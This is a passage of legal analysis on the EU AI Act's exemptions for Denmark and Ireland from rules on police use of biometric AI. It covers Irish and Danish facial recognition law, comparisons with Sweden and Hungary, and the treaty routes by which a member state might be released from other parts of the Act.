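- It rests on Article 16.
- It concerns the processing of personal data by member states, so it does not cover a company acting for its own purposes.
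- The state is carrying out activities within Chapter 4 of Title V (judicial cooperation in criminal matters) or Chapter 5 (police cooperation).

The last condition excludes borders and asylum, which are in Chapter 2. Article 6a sets the same conditions for Ireland and adds another, discussed below.

Articles 2a and 6a affect only whether a rule binds Denmark and Ireland, so both governments could still vote in the Council on the whole AI Act, including the police rules that would not apply to them.

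### The exempted rules, one by one

Recital 41 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lists the provisions that do not bind Denmark, and recital 40 has the same list for Ireland. Some exemptions cover a whole rule and others only part of one. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* contains the original text of the bans.

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The ban does not cover software that helps officers assess a person's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link that person to it.

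The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it, but the exemption covers only use. A company therefore may not sell the system to Danish or Irish police. The police probably may not build their own either, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The exemption thus has little practical value, though it might help a force that already had such a system when the ban took effect in February 2025, or one that used a general analysis tool in this way.

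Article 5(1)(g) bans **biometric categorisation** systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers sale, putting into service and use. The Danish and Irish exemptions apply only to use in police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters, so a shop in Copenhagen or an employer in Cork is not exempt. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data in any member state, so police elsewhere can also sort images to some extent.

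Denmark and Ireland gain the most from their opt-outs in real-time identification. Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of these systems by or for law enforcement in public places, not their sale. Recitals 40 and 41 exempt the two states from the whole ban and from the detailed rules that accompany it in Article 5(2) to (6).

In other member states, live identification is illegal unless national law permits it. Even then, police may use it only for three purposes:

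- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later. They may look only for specific individuals. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in urgent cases the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also notify the supervisory authorities of each use, and those authorities report to the Commission every year.

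None of this binds Danish police. As far as the AI Act is concerned, they may use live identification unless another law forbids it, whereas German or French police may use it only if a national law allows it.

**Article 26(10)** covers post-remote identification, which means searching recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. Police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when they first identify a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. Untargeted searches are illegal, and police may not take a decision that harms someone based on the software's output alone. They must record each use in the case file and report on their use every year. Denmark and Ireland are exempt from the whole of Article 26(10), which will start to apply elsewhere in December 2027.

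### The condition on Ireland's exemption

Under recital 40 and Article 6a of Protocol 21, Ireland is exempt only where it has stayed out of the rules on police or criminal justice cooperation that would oblige it to follow rules based on Article 16, as the European Commission's text shows. Recital 41 does not contain this condition.

The purpose is to prevent Ireland from joining a data-sharing scheme without accepting its safeguards. If Ireland joined an EU system for exchanging facial images that required members to follow certain data protection rules, those rules would bind Irish police when they used the system. The police could still be exempt in work unconnected to the system, such as searching CCTV recordings for a burglar in Limerick.

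It is less clear how much of the AI Act this condition brings back for Ireland. On a narrow reading, a cooperation measure triggers the condition only if it requires compliance with the AI Act's own police rules. Few measures are likely to do that, since many are older than the Act. On a broader reading, a measure triggers the condition if it requires compliance with EU data protection law in general, and Ireland's exemption could then be much smaller than Denmark's. The narrow reading seems closer to the wording, because the safeguards Ireland must accept are the ones the cooperation measure requires. The Court does not appear to have decided the question, and recital 40 does not list the measures that count.

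This condition matters more because Ireland's policy is to join as many justice measures as possible, and each one it joins could narrow the exemption even if Ireland makes no decision about AI.

William Fry's *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*, a law firm's guide, lists the exempted articles correctly but omits this condition. It also wrongly cites recital 40 for the claim that Ireland may put the rules into its own law. Ireland is free to do so, but the recital does not mention it. The formal opt-in procedure is probably unavailable, because it covers only Title V measures and the AI Act is not one. If Ireland wants its police to face the same limits as police in other states, the simplest way is to pass a national law.

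### What still binds both states

Apart from the listed provisions, the AI Act applies in Denmark and Ireland as it does in the rest of the EU. The opt-outs do not affect the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and school. They also do not affect the rules for providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

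Police forces also keep most of their duties as deployers. The exemption removes one paragraph of Article 26 and leaves the rest, including human oversight. It does not cover Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments. Danish police do not have to carry out the assessment that Article 5 requires before live identification, but Article 27 will require one anyway once the high-risk rules start to apply.

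The AI Act's high-risk rules for software that assesses asylum claims will bind Danish and Irish immigration authorities, even though Protocol 22 exempts Denmark from EU asylum law and Protocol 21 exempts Ireland unless it opts in. This is because the rules are based on Article 114.

Danish and Irish legislation reflects these limits. The October 2025 guide from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, states that the ban on live identification does not apply in Denmark and that the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation apply only in part. The data protection agency supervises what remains of those two bans, and the digital agency supervises the other five in the original Act. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a bill to divide supervision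 among more authorities stalled this spring because of the Danish election.

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, has passed an enforcement law, the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026). The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a new AI Office of Ireland and supervisors' powers to demand documentation, training data and source code from providers of high-risk systems. A provider that refuses commits an offence.

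### What a recital can do

The Danish and Irish exemptions appear only in the Act's recitals. Articles 5 and 26 do not mention either country, so anyone who read only the Act's binding articles would think both articles applied to police in all 27 member states. The Court has long held that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a binding article.

The exemptions are nevertheless valid, because they come from the protocols, which rank above the AI Act. Denmark would still be exempt if the legislators had left out recital 41. A recital cannot create an exemption that the protocols do not support. The 2011 traffic directive also had recitals stating that it did not bind the UK, Ireland or Denmark, but they could not exempt those countries once the Court had found that the directive belonged under the EU's transport powers.

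Courts and lawyers still need Recitals 40 and 41 as evidence of what the legislators intended, because the operative articles do not state which of them rest on Article 16.

The exemption probably covers purely domestic policing, but the protocols do not settle the question. They refer to activities within the treaty chapters on police and judicial *cooperation*, and the recitals repeat this wording. A person whom Danish police identified on a Copenhagen street could therefore argue that the exemption does not apply to a local investigation involving no cooperation with another state. The Danish guide assumes that it does apply, since it treats the whole ban on live identification as inapplicable. The recitals support the guide's reading because they list the entire ban, which mostly concerns national policing. The exemption would also achieve very little if it covered only cross-border cases.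 But a court would have to decide the question from the protocol, and the guide would not bind it.

### An example: selling face-matching software to two police forces

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that compares faces in live or recorded video with a police database. Its two customers are the German police and the Danish police.

| Issue | German police | Danish police |
| --- | --- | --- |
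| Company's duties as provider | Full high-risk requirements from December 2027 | Same |
| Selling a feature that infers religion or ethnicity from faces | Banned | Same |
| Building the database by untargeted scraping of photos online | Banned | Same |
| Live search in a public place | Banned unless German law allows it; then only for the listed purposes and with approval | No limit under Article 5(1)(h); other law decides |
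| Search of recordings for a known suspect | Approval required from December 2027 | No approval required under the AI Act |
| Human oversight and fundamental rights assessment | Required from December 2027 | Same |

The company must meet the same requirements before either sale, so it cannot offer Denmark a cheaper version that skips them. Remote biometric identification is on the Act's high-risk list, so all the provider duties apply. The company must also design the system so that two people can check a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police work.

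The differences begin when officers use the software. German police who want to scan a railway station for a murder suspect need a German law that permits it, a completed rights assessment and, except in an emergency, prior approval. The AI Act does not require Danish police to meet any of these conditions for live use, though they must still check Danish law. The Act's separate duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights will apply to Danish police from December 2027.

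If the company later sells the same software to the Irish police, it will have the same duties as a provider. But the Irish police will need to check whether a particular search falls under an EU cooperation scheme that Ireland has joined. If it does, some of the rules that bind the German police may bind them too.

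## What have Denmark and Ireland done with their freedom over police AI?

Denmark and Ireland are the only states exempt from part of the AI Act, so only their police rules can show whether an exemption lowers standards in practice. Neither country has used its freedom to introduce live facial recognition. Danish police may search recorded images under a 2024 political decision. Ireland passed a law in July 2026 that also covers only recordings, but it lets police search them without prior approval from a judge or other authority. From December 2027, police in most of the EU will need such approval. The most disputed part of the Irish law allows searches on behalf of foreign police, which critics think could help those forces avoid their own rules.

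### Denmark's decision of 2024

In 2024 the Danish government allowed the police to use facial recognition when investigating serious crime. It did not allow real-time use, although Denmark is exempt from the AI Act's ban on it.

The main legal criticism is that the permission rests on political decisions and that no statute sets out when police may use the technology and who must approve it. The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has also asked the police about it.

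The criticism is based on law that applies to Denmark regardless of the AI Act. Denmark has implemented the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data. Article 10 of the directive lets police use biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and, with narrow exceptions, only where the law authorises it. Danish police can cite the general legislation that implements the directive, so the dispute is about whether general legislation is enough for such an intrusive tool.

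The European Court of Human Rights gave the critics some support in *Glukhin v Russia* (July 2023). Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify a man who travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and it considered detailed rules and strong safeguards essential when police use this technology. A Danish murder investigation is much easier to justify than the pursuit of a peaceful protester, but the court's point about detailed rules applies to both.

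The AI Act exemption explains little of what Denmark has done so far. Article 26(10), the rule on searching recordings, does not yet bind anyone, so Danish police would have had the same freedom in 2024 without Denmark's opt-out. The exemption will matter more once that rule applies elsewhere.

### Ireland's "biometric analysis"

Ireland has legislated to give biometric tools to its national police, An Garda Síochána. The government decided to do so in June 2023 and published an outline of the bill that December. A parliamentary committee made 32 recommendations on the outline in February 2024, according to *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a briefing for members of parliament (McLaughlin, 2025). The bill itself followed in December 2025, and the president signed it on 16 July 2026.

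The outline used the AI Act's term, "biometric identification", but the bill replaced it with "biometric analysis", which does not appear in the AI Act. Under section 43A, inserted by the Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), the new term covers software that recognises and categorises physical or behavioural features in material from an investigation. Police may apply the software to people in general, to a particular person whose name they do not know, or to one they have already identified.

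If gardaí had 300 hours of CCTV footage from around the scene of a stabbing, they could use the software to find everyone with a certain build, find every appearance of an unknown man in a red jacket, or trace a named suspect. They could not compare the unknown man's face with a database of named people, because the Irish law defines that as biometric identification and excludes it.

Police may use the tool for four purposes:

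- to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute "arrestable offences", which carry a possible prison sentence of five years or more;
- to protect the security of the state;
- to search for missing people;
- to cooperate with foreign law enforcement agencies on criminal offences.

Under the law, police may analyse recordings but not live images, and must have reasonable grounds to suspect the person they are looking for, unless that person is missing or a victim. An officer or other member of Garda staff must check that a result is reliable before the police use it. Police must immediately destroy results that do not lead to a match, and keep a written list of every use. Anyone who knowingly falsifies or conceals results without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison.

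The Garda Commissioner must also draft codes of practice that limit where and over what period police may use the tool. Each new code requires a human rights assessment, consultation with bodies including the Data Protection Commission, and approval by both houses of parliament. A designated judge reviews how the powers work in practice and reports to the prime minister at least once a year. The powers take effect only when the justice minister brings them into force by order.

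However, the law does not require anyone to approve a search in advance, and the judge's review comes afterwards. Section 43C(4) also presumes that a search is necessary and proportionate if it follows the statute and any applicable code. This presumption fits poorly with the Law Enforcement Directive. In a Bulgarian case in January 2023 (C-205/21), the Court of Justice held that police may not systematically collect biometric data from everyone accused of an intentional offence without assessing whether this is strictly necessary. An Irish court could reconcile the two by treating the presumption as rebuttable on the facts of a case.

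### Does the new term avoid EU law?

Critics think the government chose the new term to escape the AI Act. Senator Alice-Mary Higgins told the Seanad, the upper house, that it was a way to "sidestep" European legislation, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, replied that the AI Act has direct effect whatever the Irish parliament does. He said biometric analysis is a way to filter or sort information faster, while identification involves checking it against a database.

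The AI Act's definition of identification seems wider than the Irish one. It refers to comparing a person's biometric data with data "stored in a database", and does not require the people in the database to be named. Róisín Á Costello, a barrister and law professor, and Olga Cronin, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, point out in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights* that the Irish text adds this requirement. They cite draft Commission guidelines and guidance from the EU's data protection board in support of the wider reading.

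O'Callaghan's explanation helped the critics. *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement*, a post in The Gist, an Irish newsletter on law and technology, quotes him as saying that analysis is "trying to identify unidentified individuals" and working out whether people on two screens are the same person. On the wider reading, matching faces across two recordings can be identification even if nobody learns the person's name. The critics have the stronger case on the word "named", though the government could still argue that a folder of CCTV footage is not a "database".

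Ireland cannot change the meaning of an EU regulation by defining a term in its own law. If the software performs remote biometric identification as the AI Act defines it, it is high-risk in Ireland too, and all the duties that the opt-out leaves in place apply. McLaughlin was more cautious, finding that the vague term made the software's classification under the Act uncertain.

Ireland could probably have left out prior approval even if it had used the AI Act's own vocabulary instead of a new term, because its opt-out already covers Article 26(10). The exception is a search governed by an EU cooperation scheme whose data protection rules bind Ireland. The two posts by The Gist on the law quote Article 26(10) as the safeguard that Ireland is evading, but do not mention that the opt-out covers it.

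The Irish law offers some evidence that an exemption can lower standards. It lacks a safeguard that most other states, which have no exemption, will be legally required to provide after December 2027. It is harder to say whether the exemption caused the omission, because the government defended the bill mainly by arguing that analysis differs from identification.

### The late amendment for foreign police

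The fourth purpose, cooperation with foreign agencies, was a late addition. When the government announced the bill in December 2025, it listed only serious offences, state security and missing people. According to The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* (2026), the bill had the same three purposes when the Dáil, the lower house, passed it on 13 May 2026. Catherine Ardagh, a junior justice minister, then introduced the fourth in the Seanad. The amended bill had to return to the Dáil, where the Oireachtas' *Order of business 7-9 July 2026* (2026) allowed at most one hour for all the Seanad's amendments.

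The amendment removed the threshold of seriousness for foreign cases. In their own investigations, Gardaí need an offence with a possible five-year sentence, but any criminal offence is enough when they are cooperating with a foreign force. They may also search for someone they reasonably suspect of threatening the security of "another state". Irish police can therefore do more for a foreign force than in their own investigations, even though the law's sponsors presented it as a tool against serious crime.

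The definition of a foreign agency is also broad. It covers any police force or other authority outside Ireland that is responsible for dealing with crime, so it includes forces in London, Washington and Ankara as well as those in the EU. The section does not expressly require that the conduct also be a crime in Ireland.

The enacted definition is also wider than the one The Gist printed while the bill was in the Seanad. The earlier version allowed analysis of a known individual "for the purpose of localising" that person. The final text has the word "including" before this phrase, so finding out where someone went is now only one example of what police may do.

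### Could other forces send their footage to Dublin?

The Gist argues that these changes make Ireland a "laundromat" for biometric evidence. A foreign police force that wanted to avoid judicial oversight at home would send its footage to the Garda for analysis. The foreign force would never run the software, and the gardaí who did would not need approval. The newsletter compares this to the US practice of "parallel construction", in which police conceal how they found a suspect and present the court with other evidence, which prevents defendants from challenging the original method.

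The argument has a basis in Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority, to seek approval. If a detective in Hamburg emails footage to Dublin and gardaí run the search on their own system, the natural reading is that the Garda is the deployer. The Garda is generally exempt, and the Hamburg police have not used a system.

But there are several obstacles, and the simplest is timing. Article 26(10) does not apply until December 2027, so when The Gist wrote in August 2026, the Hamburg police had no duty under it that they could avoid. Their national law might already restrict such searches, but that is a separate issue.

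The Irish law may not allow the search either. Under section 43C(5), gardaí may use only biometric data from documents they "obtained in the course of the relevant investigation concerned". If this requires an Irish investigation, gardaí could help French police find a suspect in footage gathered in Dublin, but could not process a hard drive from Paris for a case with no Irish connection. But the wording does not rule out the critics' reading, because gardaí do "obtain" footage when a foreign force sends it, and a court might accept the foreign case as the relevant investigation. The government could close this gap most easily in the code of practice.

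Even on the critics' reading, the service would be limited. Gardaí could find a known suspect in foreign footage or link an unknown person's appearances in different recordings, but they could not identify a face by searching a database, which is often what investigators most want. They also could not run a live search, so no force could use the new law to avoid the AI Act's ban on real-time identification.

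Irish data protection law would also apply. Ireland has a conditional exemption from the Law Enforcement Directive, similar to its exemption from the AI Act's police rules, but McLaughlin notes that its Data Protection Act 2018 implements the directive anyway. Gardaí would therefore have to justify a search as strictly necessary, and they would need further safeguards to send results outside the EU. These requirements reduce the risk in trivial cases but do not replace the missing approval, because the directive does not generally require a judge to authorise a search in advance.

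The Hamburg police would also need a legal basis and a good reason to send footage abroad, because sending it is itself a use of personal data. Article 26(10) bars law enforcement authorities, whether or not they are the deployer, from taking a decision that harms someone solely on the basis of the software's output. That rule should still bind the Hamburg police when they act on a result from Dublin. EU states also have a treaty duty of sincere cooperation, so a government that routinely sent footage to Ireland to avoid its own courts would risk an infringement case.

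One rule aimed at this kind of evasion does not cover Ireland. Under the 2014 directive on the European Investigation Order, an authority may ask another state for an investigative measure only if it could have ordered the same measure under the same conditions at home. Ireland stayed out of that directive when the EU adopted it. While it remains outside, police who seek Ireland's help must use other channels, and this test does not apply. The test would apply if Ireland joined, which would fit its policy of taking part in as many justice measures as possible.

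Ireland's exemption is also weakest in cross-border cases. A request from another EU force is more likely than a purely Irish case to fall under a cooperation measure that Ireland has joined, and that measure's data protection rules might require the Garda to seek approval despite the exemption. The scope of the condition on Ireland's exemption is unsettled, so neither the critics nor the government can be sure of the outcome.

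The critics have found a plausible gap, but they overstate how easy it would be to exploit. The Gist gives no example of a foreign force that has used it. The Gist also cites against the amendment O'Callaghan's remark that the Irish definitions apply "irrespective of what the AI Act says", but that remark came from an earlier debate about terminology. The most likely problem is an occasional request in which nobody asks whether the sending force would have needed approval at home. The government has not given a full answer either. O'Callaghan defends the bill as a way to sort footage faster, but that does not explain why foreign cases need no minimum level of seriousness.

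### Ireland's plans for live identification

The Irish government also plans a second law that would let police compare faces in recorded and live footage with a database. In December 2025 it approved work on an outline of the law. McLaughlin reports that Prüm II, a 2024 EU regulation on exchanging police data, requires Ireland to set up such a database. The planned law is therefore partly a result of European cooperation, and the condition on Ireland's exemption is likely to apply to searches under Prüm II.

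The Government of Ireland's announcement, *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures Government approval to publish legislation*, states that the purpose of live identification "will comply with Article 5 of the EU AI Act". Biometric Update's *Irish justice minister wants real-time FRT, gait biometrics in police investigative toolkit* reports that the government has in mind cases of imminent threat to life, and that the tools could recognise people by their gait as well as their faces.

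Ireland does not have to limit live identification to the purposes in Article 5, but its government has said it will. This promise is the best evidence that an exempt state may follow the AI Act voluntarily. However, it does not cover Article 5's other conditions, such as prior approval. A later government could drop the promise, and the Commission could not enforce it through the AI Act.

### Sweden and Hungary, which have no exemption

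Even states fully bound by the AI Act can allow their police to use live facial recognition in public. Sweden did so in 2026, when it took up the option in Article 5 and passed a law. Danish and Irish police do not yet use the technology, even though Denmark and Ireland have more freedom under the Act.

The AI Act changes the conditions for these searches. Swedish police may search only for the purposes listed in Article 5 and need approval for each use, and the Swedish parliament cannot remove either requirement. If Denmark passed a similar law, its parliament could leave out both requirements, subject to data protection and human rights law.

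Hungary went much further. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that breach its restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, a ban aimed at Budapest Pride. The legislation also allowed police to use facial recognition to identify participants, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Tens of thousands of people marched in June 2025 despite the ban.

Whether this is legal under the AI Act depends partly on how quickly police identify people. Article 5 does not permit live identification of people for attending a banned march, so a live search for participants would be illegal. Hungary could argue that its police would identify people afterwards from recorded images, which Article 5(1)(h) does not cover. But the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. A search days later would fall under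 Article 26(10), which from December 2027 will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. A search to fine people for a minor offence would be hard to defend under that rule. The Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights already apply, and *Glukhin* is an obvious precedent for anyone police identify at a peaceful protest.

In 2025 the Commission said it was assessing whether the Hungarian law complied with EU law, but it does not appear to have brought an infringement case under the AI Act over the facial recognition rules. Slow enforcement makes a binding rule less effective, but the Commission can still take Hungary to the Court of Justice for breaching Article 5, which it could not do to Denmark over live identification by police.

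### How much can four countries prove?

Denmark and Ireland have so far limited facial recognition to recordings, while Sweden has authorised live searches and Hungary has allowed its police to use facial recognition on people at banned marches. This evidence does not support the claim that an exemption leads to the most intrusive forms of policing. It also does not show that exemptions are harmless, because Ireland's law does not require prior approval and the opt-out would allow Ireland to keep that law unchanged after 2027.

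Any more precise claim about cause would be guesswork, because there are only four countries and they differ in many ways besides the AI Act. For example, concern about gang violence has shaped policing policy in Sweden, while the Hungarian law was part of a political campaign against Pride. The countries also acted at different times and authorised different tools, so comparing a Danish search of recordings directly with a live Swedish search is of limited use.

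The largest problem is that the relevant rule does not yet apply. Before December 2027, Article 26(10) can cause differences between exempt and bound states only where governments are preparing for it. A better test will be possible in 2028. If bound states then require approval for these searches and Denmark and Ireland still do not, the exemption will be the most likely explanation, especially if either government has cited it as a reason not to change its law. If both have adopted similar checks through their own laws or codes of practice, the exemption will have made little difference to the people police search for.

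## Could a member state lawfully be released from other parts of the AI Act?

The Danish and Irish protocols release police forces from a few rules. A government that wanted relief from the rest of the Act, such as the duties on high-risk systems or general-purpose models, would need another legal route, and there are six possible ones. Only a new protocol could permanently release one named state, and all 27 states would have to agree to it. An amendment to the Act could give every state the same option and would need much less agreement. The other four routes offer only short delays or mainly help states that want more protection than the Act provides. The closest single-market precedent is a 2015 directive that lets states keep genetically modified crops out of their fields, and it also allows only stricter rules.

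A member state cannot release itself from parts of the AI Act. In the 1970s an EU regulation required lorries to carry tachographs, which record drivers' hours. The UK kept them voluntary and warned that making them compulsory would cause strikes. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled (Case 128/78) that a state may not refuse to apply the parts of a regulation it opposes.

### A new protocol

Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out how to change primary law. A government, the European Parliament or the Commission proposes a change, and EU leaders decide by simple majority whether to examine it. For a large revision they call a convention that includes members of national parliaments, but they can skip the convention for a small revision if the European Parliament consents. The governments must then agree on the text unanimously, and every state must ratify it under its own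 constitution, in some cases after a referendum. A simplified procedure covers the part of the TFEU that contains Article 114, but it also requires unanimity and approval by every state.

A protocol could cover anything up to the whole AI Act. Under Article 51 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, protocols form part of the treaties, so the Court of Justice can interpret a protocol but cannot strike it down. The protocol would have to state clearly that the rules do not bind the country, since N.S. showed that the Court will not read a clarification as an exemption. It would also have to mention internal market rules, because copying the Danish protocol's reference to justice and police measures would leave the rules based on Article 114 in force.

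The main obstacle is political, because any of the other 26 governments can refuse or ask for something in return. Even an uncontroversial protocol takes years. In June 2009, a year after Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, EU leaders promised Ireland a protocol confirming that the treaty did not affect its constitutional protection of the right to life, its tax powers or its military neutrality. The UK passed an act approving the protocol in January 2013. The protocol entered into force in December 2014, five and a half years after the promise, although the other states gave up nothing by agreeing to it. A government that began now would probably have to apply the high-risk rules for several years before a protocol released it.

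Countries joining the EU have a better opportunity to get exemptions, because they can negotiate them in their accession treaties. These treaties have the same rank as a protocol and, like a protocol, require ratification by every member state.

### An option in an amended AI Act

An option would go through the ordinary legislative procedure, so no single government could normally veto it. If the Commission opposed the option, however, the Council could add it only unanimously. The procedure can be quick. EUbusiness reported the Council's final approval of the Digital Omnibus just over seven months after the Commission proposed it.

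In principle, the Act could let member states opt out of any of its rules, but the Court of Justice could review such an option. A law based on Article 114 must genuinely improve the internal market. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising, partly because it did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it. An option that let each government waive the duties on high-risk systems would be open to a similar challenge, because it would bring back the national differences the Act was meant to remove. The option would also have to comply with the Charter. Article 114(3) also requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes internal market laws on health, safety or consumers, and requires Parliament and the Council to seek the same.

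A government that wanted an advantage over its neighbours could not stop them from using the same option. If Parliament and the Council come to agree with critics such as Raposo that the high-risk rules are too demanding, it would also be simpler to reduce the duties for everyone.

### Why an amendment could hardly name one state

Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires the EU to respect the equality of member states before the treaties. This restricts Parliament and the Council when they legislate, but a protocol can still name a particular state because protocols are part of the treaties.

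The usual test is whether two situations are comparable. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar restated it in an opinion extracted in FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-364/24 and C‑393/24 / Opinion* (2025). Comparable situations must be treated the same way, and different situations differently, unless there is an objective justification for doing otherwise. For example, Cyprus and Malta do not have to put several EU rail directives into national law while they have no railways, and other governments have no grounds to object because the two countries' situation is different.

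A similar difference is hard to find for AI. Software that rejects a job applicant in Budapest can do the same harm in Vienna. A small state might have few qualified inspectors, or few companies that build systems in its language. These are good reasons for technical help or a later deadline, but not for a permanent exemption, because people in that state face the same risks. A government that merely disliked the rules would have an even weaker case.

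The Court gives legislators wide discretion in complex fields, so a narrow, carefully reasoned exemption for one state might survive review, but a general exemption from the high-risk rules probably would not. Any other government could challenge such an exemption directly within about two months of publication, and companies could later raise the issue in national courts.

### Temporary derogations under Article 27

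Article 27 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) requires the Commission to consider how much effort its internal market proposals will demand of less developed economies, and allows it to propose special provisions for them. Any derogation must be temporary and disturb the internal market as little as possible. Parliament and the Council would then have to adopt it in legislation.

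The EU has given this kind of relief before. A 1988 directive required most member states to free capital movements by July 1990, but gave Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland until the end of 1992. A similar provision could give a poorer state two more years to make the AI systems in its public hospitals comply with the Act.

Article 27 would not help a government that objects to the Act in principle, or a rich country such as Denmark. Its use for AI has also become less likely since the Digital Omnibus, because a government would now have to explain why its economy needs a longer delay than the one every state received.

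### Stricter national rules under Article 114(4) to (6)

Article 114 contains a procedure that allows one state to depart from a harmonised rule with only the Commission's approval. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* distinguishes between old and new national rules:

- Under paragraph 4, a state may keep an existing rule because of "major needs" listed in Article 36 TFEU, which include public security and human health, or to protect the environment or the working environment.
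- Under paragraph 5, a state may introduce a new rule only to protect the environment or the working environment. It needs new scientific evidence and a problem that is specific to the state and arose after the EU adopted its law.

The state notifies the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the rule. The Commission must check whether the rule is arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. It can take up to six more months if the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health. If it does not respond in time, the rule counts as approved. Under paragraph 9, the Commission or any other state can take a government that misuses the procedure directly to the Court of Justice.

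The text does not expressly require the national rule to be stricter, so a government might argue that public security requires it to keep a laxer rule, for example on AI in power grids. But almost all the listed grounds concern protecting people or things, and in practice they have been used to justify stricter rules. The title of the European Commission's *Notification pursuant to Article 114, paragraph 4* (2024) refers to an authorisation to keep national measures "more stringent" than EU law.

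The Court has also treated the procedure as a way to obtain more protection. In *Denmark v Commission* (C-3/00, 2003), Denmark wanted to keep tighter limits on certain food additives. The Court held that a state may rely on its own assessment of a health risk if it shows that its rules protect health better than the EU rules and go no further than necessary. A government that wanted to spare its companies the cost of the AI Act could not meet that test. Lowering costs is an economic aim, which the Court does not accept under Article 36.

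The procedure is demanding even for a state that wants stricter rules. In 2003 Austria notified the Commission of a draft law to ban genetically modified crops in the province of Upper Austria. The Commission rejected the draft because Austria had neither new scientific evidence nor a problem specific to the province, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2007.

Paragraph 4 has limited use for AI because few states had AI laws to keep when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. Paragraph 5 does not mention fundamental rights, the subject of many objections to AI. Paragraph 5 might help a government that had new evidence that software for managing warehouse workers injures them, but only if the problem were specific to that country.

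### Safeguard clauses under Article 114(10)

Article 114(10) requires internal market laws to include a safeguard clause "in appropriate cases". The clause lets member states take provisional measures for the non-economic reasons listed in Article 36, under EU supervision. Parliament and the Council decide what the clause covers when they adopt the law. A government can then use the clause without asking the other states first, but the EU may overrule the measure.

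Safeguard clauses are meant for dangers that become apparent after a product is on the market. The AI Act has one, which lets national authorities restrict or withdraw a dangerous AI system. It applies to particular systems, so it does not allow a government to suspend a whole chapter of the Act. Such clauses also add restrictions rather than remove them, as an opt-out would.

Such powers are limited, as Italy found after it used a similar one in 2013 to impose an emergency ban on MON 810, a variety of genetically modified maize. Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer in north-eastern Italy, planted it anyway and was prosecuted. In 2017 the Court of Justice held (C-111/16) that a state may take emergency measures against an authorised crop only if it is evident that the crop is likely to pose a serious risk, and that uncertainty about the risk is not enough.

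### Enhanced cooperation

Enhanced cooperation lets a group of states adopt EU law that binds only them. Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires at least nine participants. The Council may authorise enhanced cooperation only as a last resort, once it has established that the EU as a whole cannot reach the same objectives within a reasonable period. The states ask the Commission for a proposal, which it may decline to make. If it makes one, the Council can authorise the cooperation with Parliament's consent. All member states may take part in the discussions, but only participants vote on the resulting law. Other states may join later.

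The AI Act already binds all 27 states, and enhanced cooperation must comply with existing EU law, so nine governments could not use it to agree on laxer duties among themselves. To release reluctant states while the rest kept the rules, Parliament and the Council would first have to repeal the relevant rules for everyone. The Council would then have to find that the EU as a whole could not adopt them, which would be hard to argue because the whole EU adopted them in 2024.

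Article 326 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* also bars enhanced cooperation from undermining the internal market, creating a barrier to trade between member states or distorting competition between them. Participants in a smaller AI Act would want to keep out other member states' systems that had not passed the required checks, which would be a barrier to trade. If they let the systems in, their own companies would bear costs that competitors avoided.

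The Court has accepted enhanced cooperation in a field close to the internal market. In 2013 it rejected Spain and Italy's challenge to a plan by 25 other states for a unitary patent, a single patent valid in all participating countries (C-274/11). But the unitary patent gave inventors an additional choice and did not release any state from an existing duty. The AI equivalent would be a group of states adding common rules, for example on compensation for harm caused by AI, a subject on which the Commission withdrew its own proposal in 2025.

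### How the GMO option works

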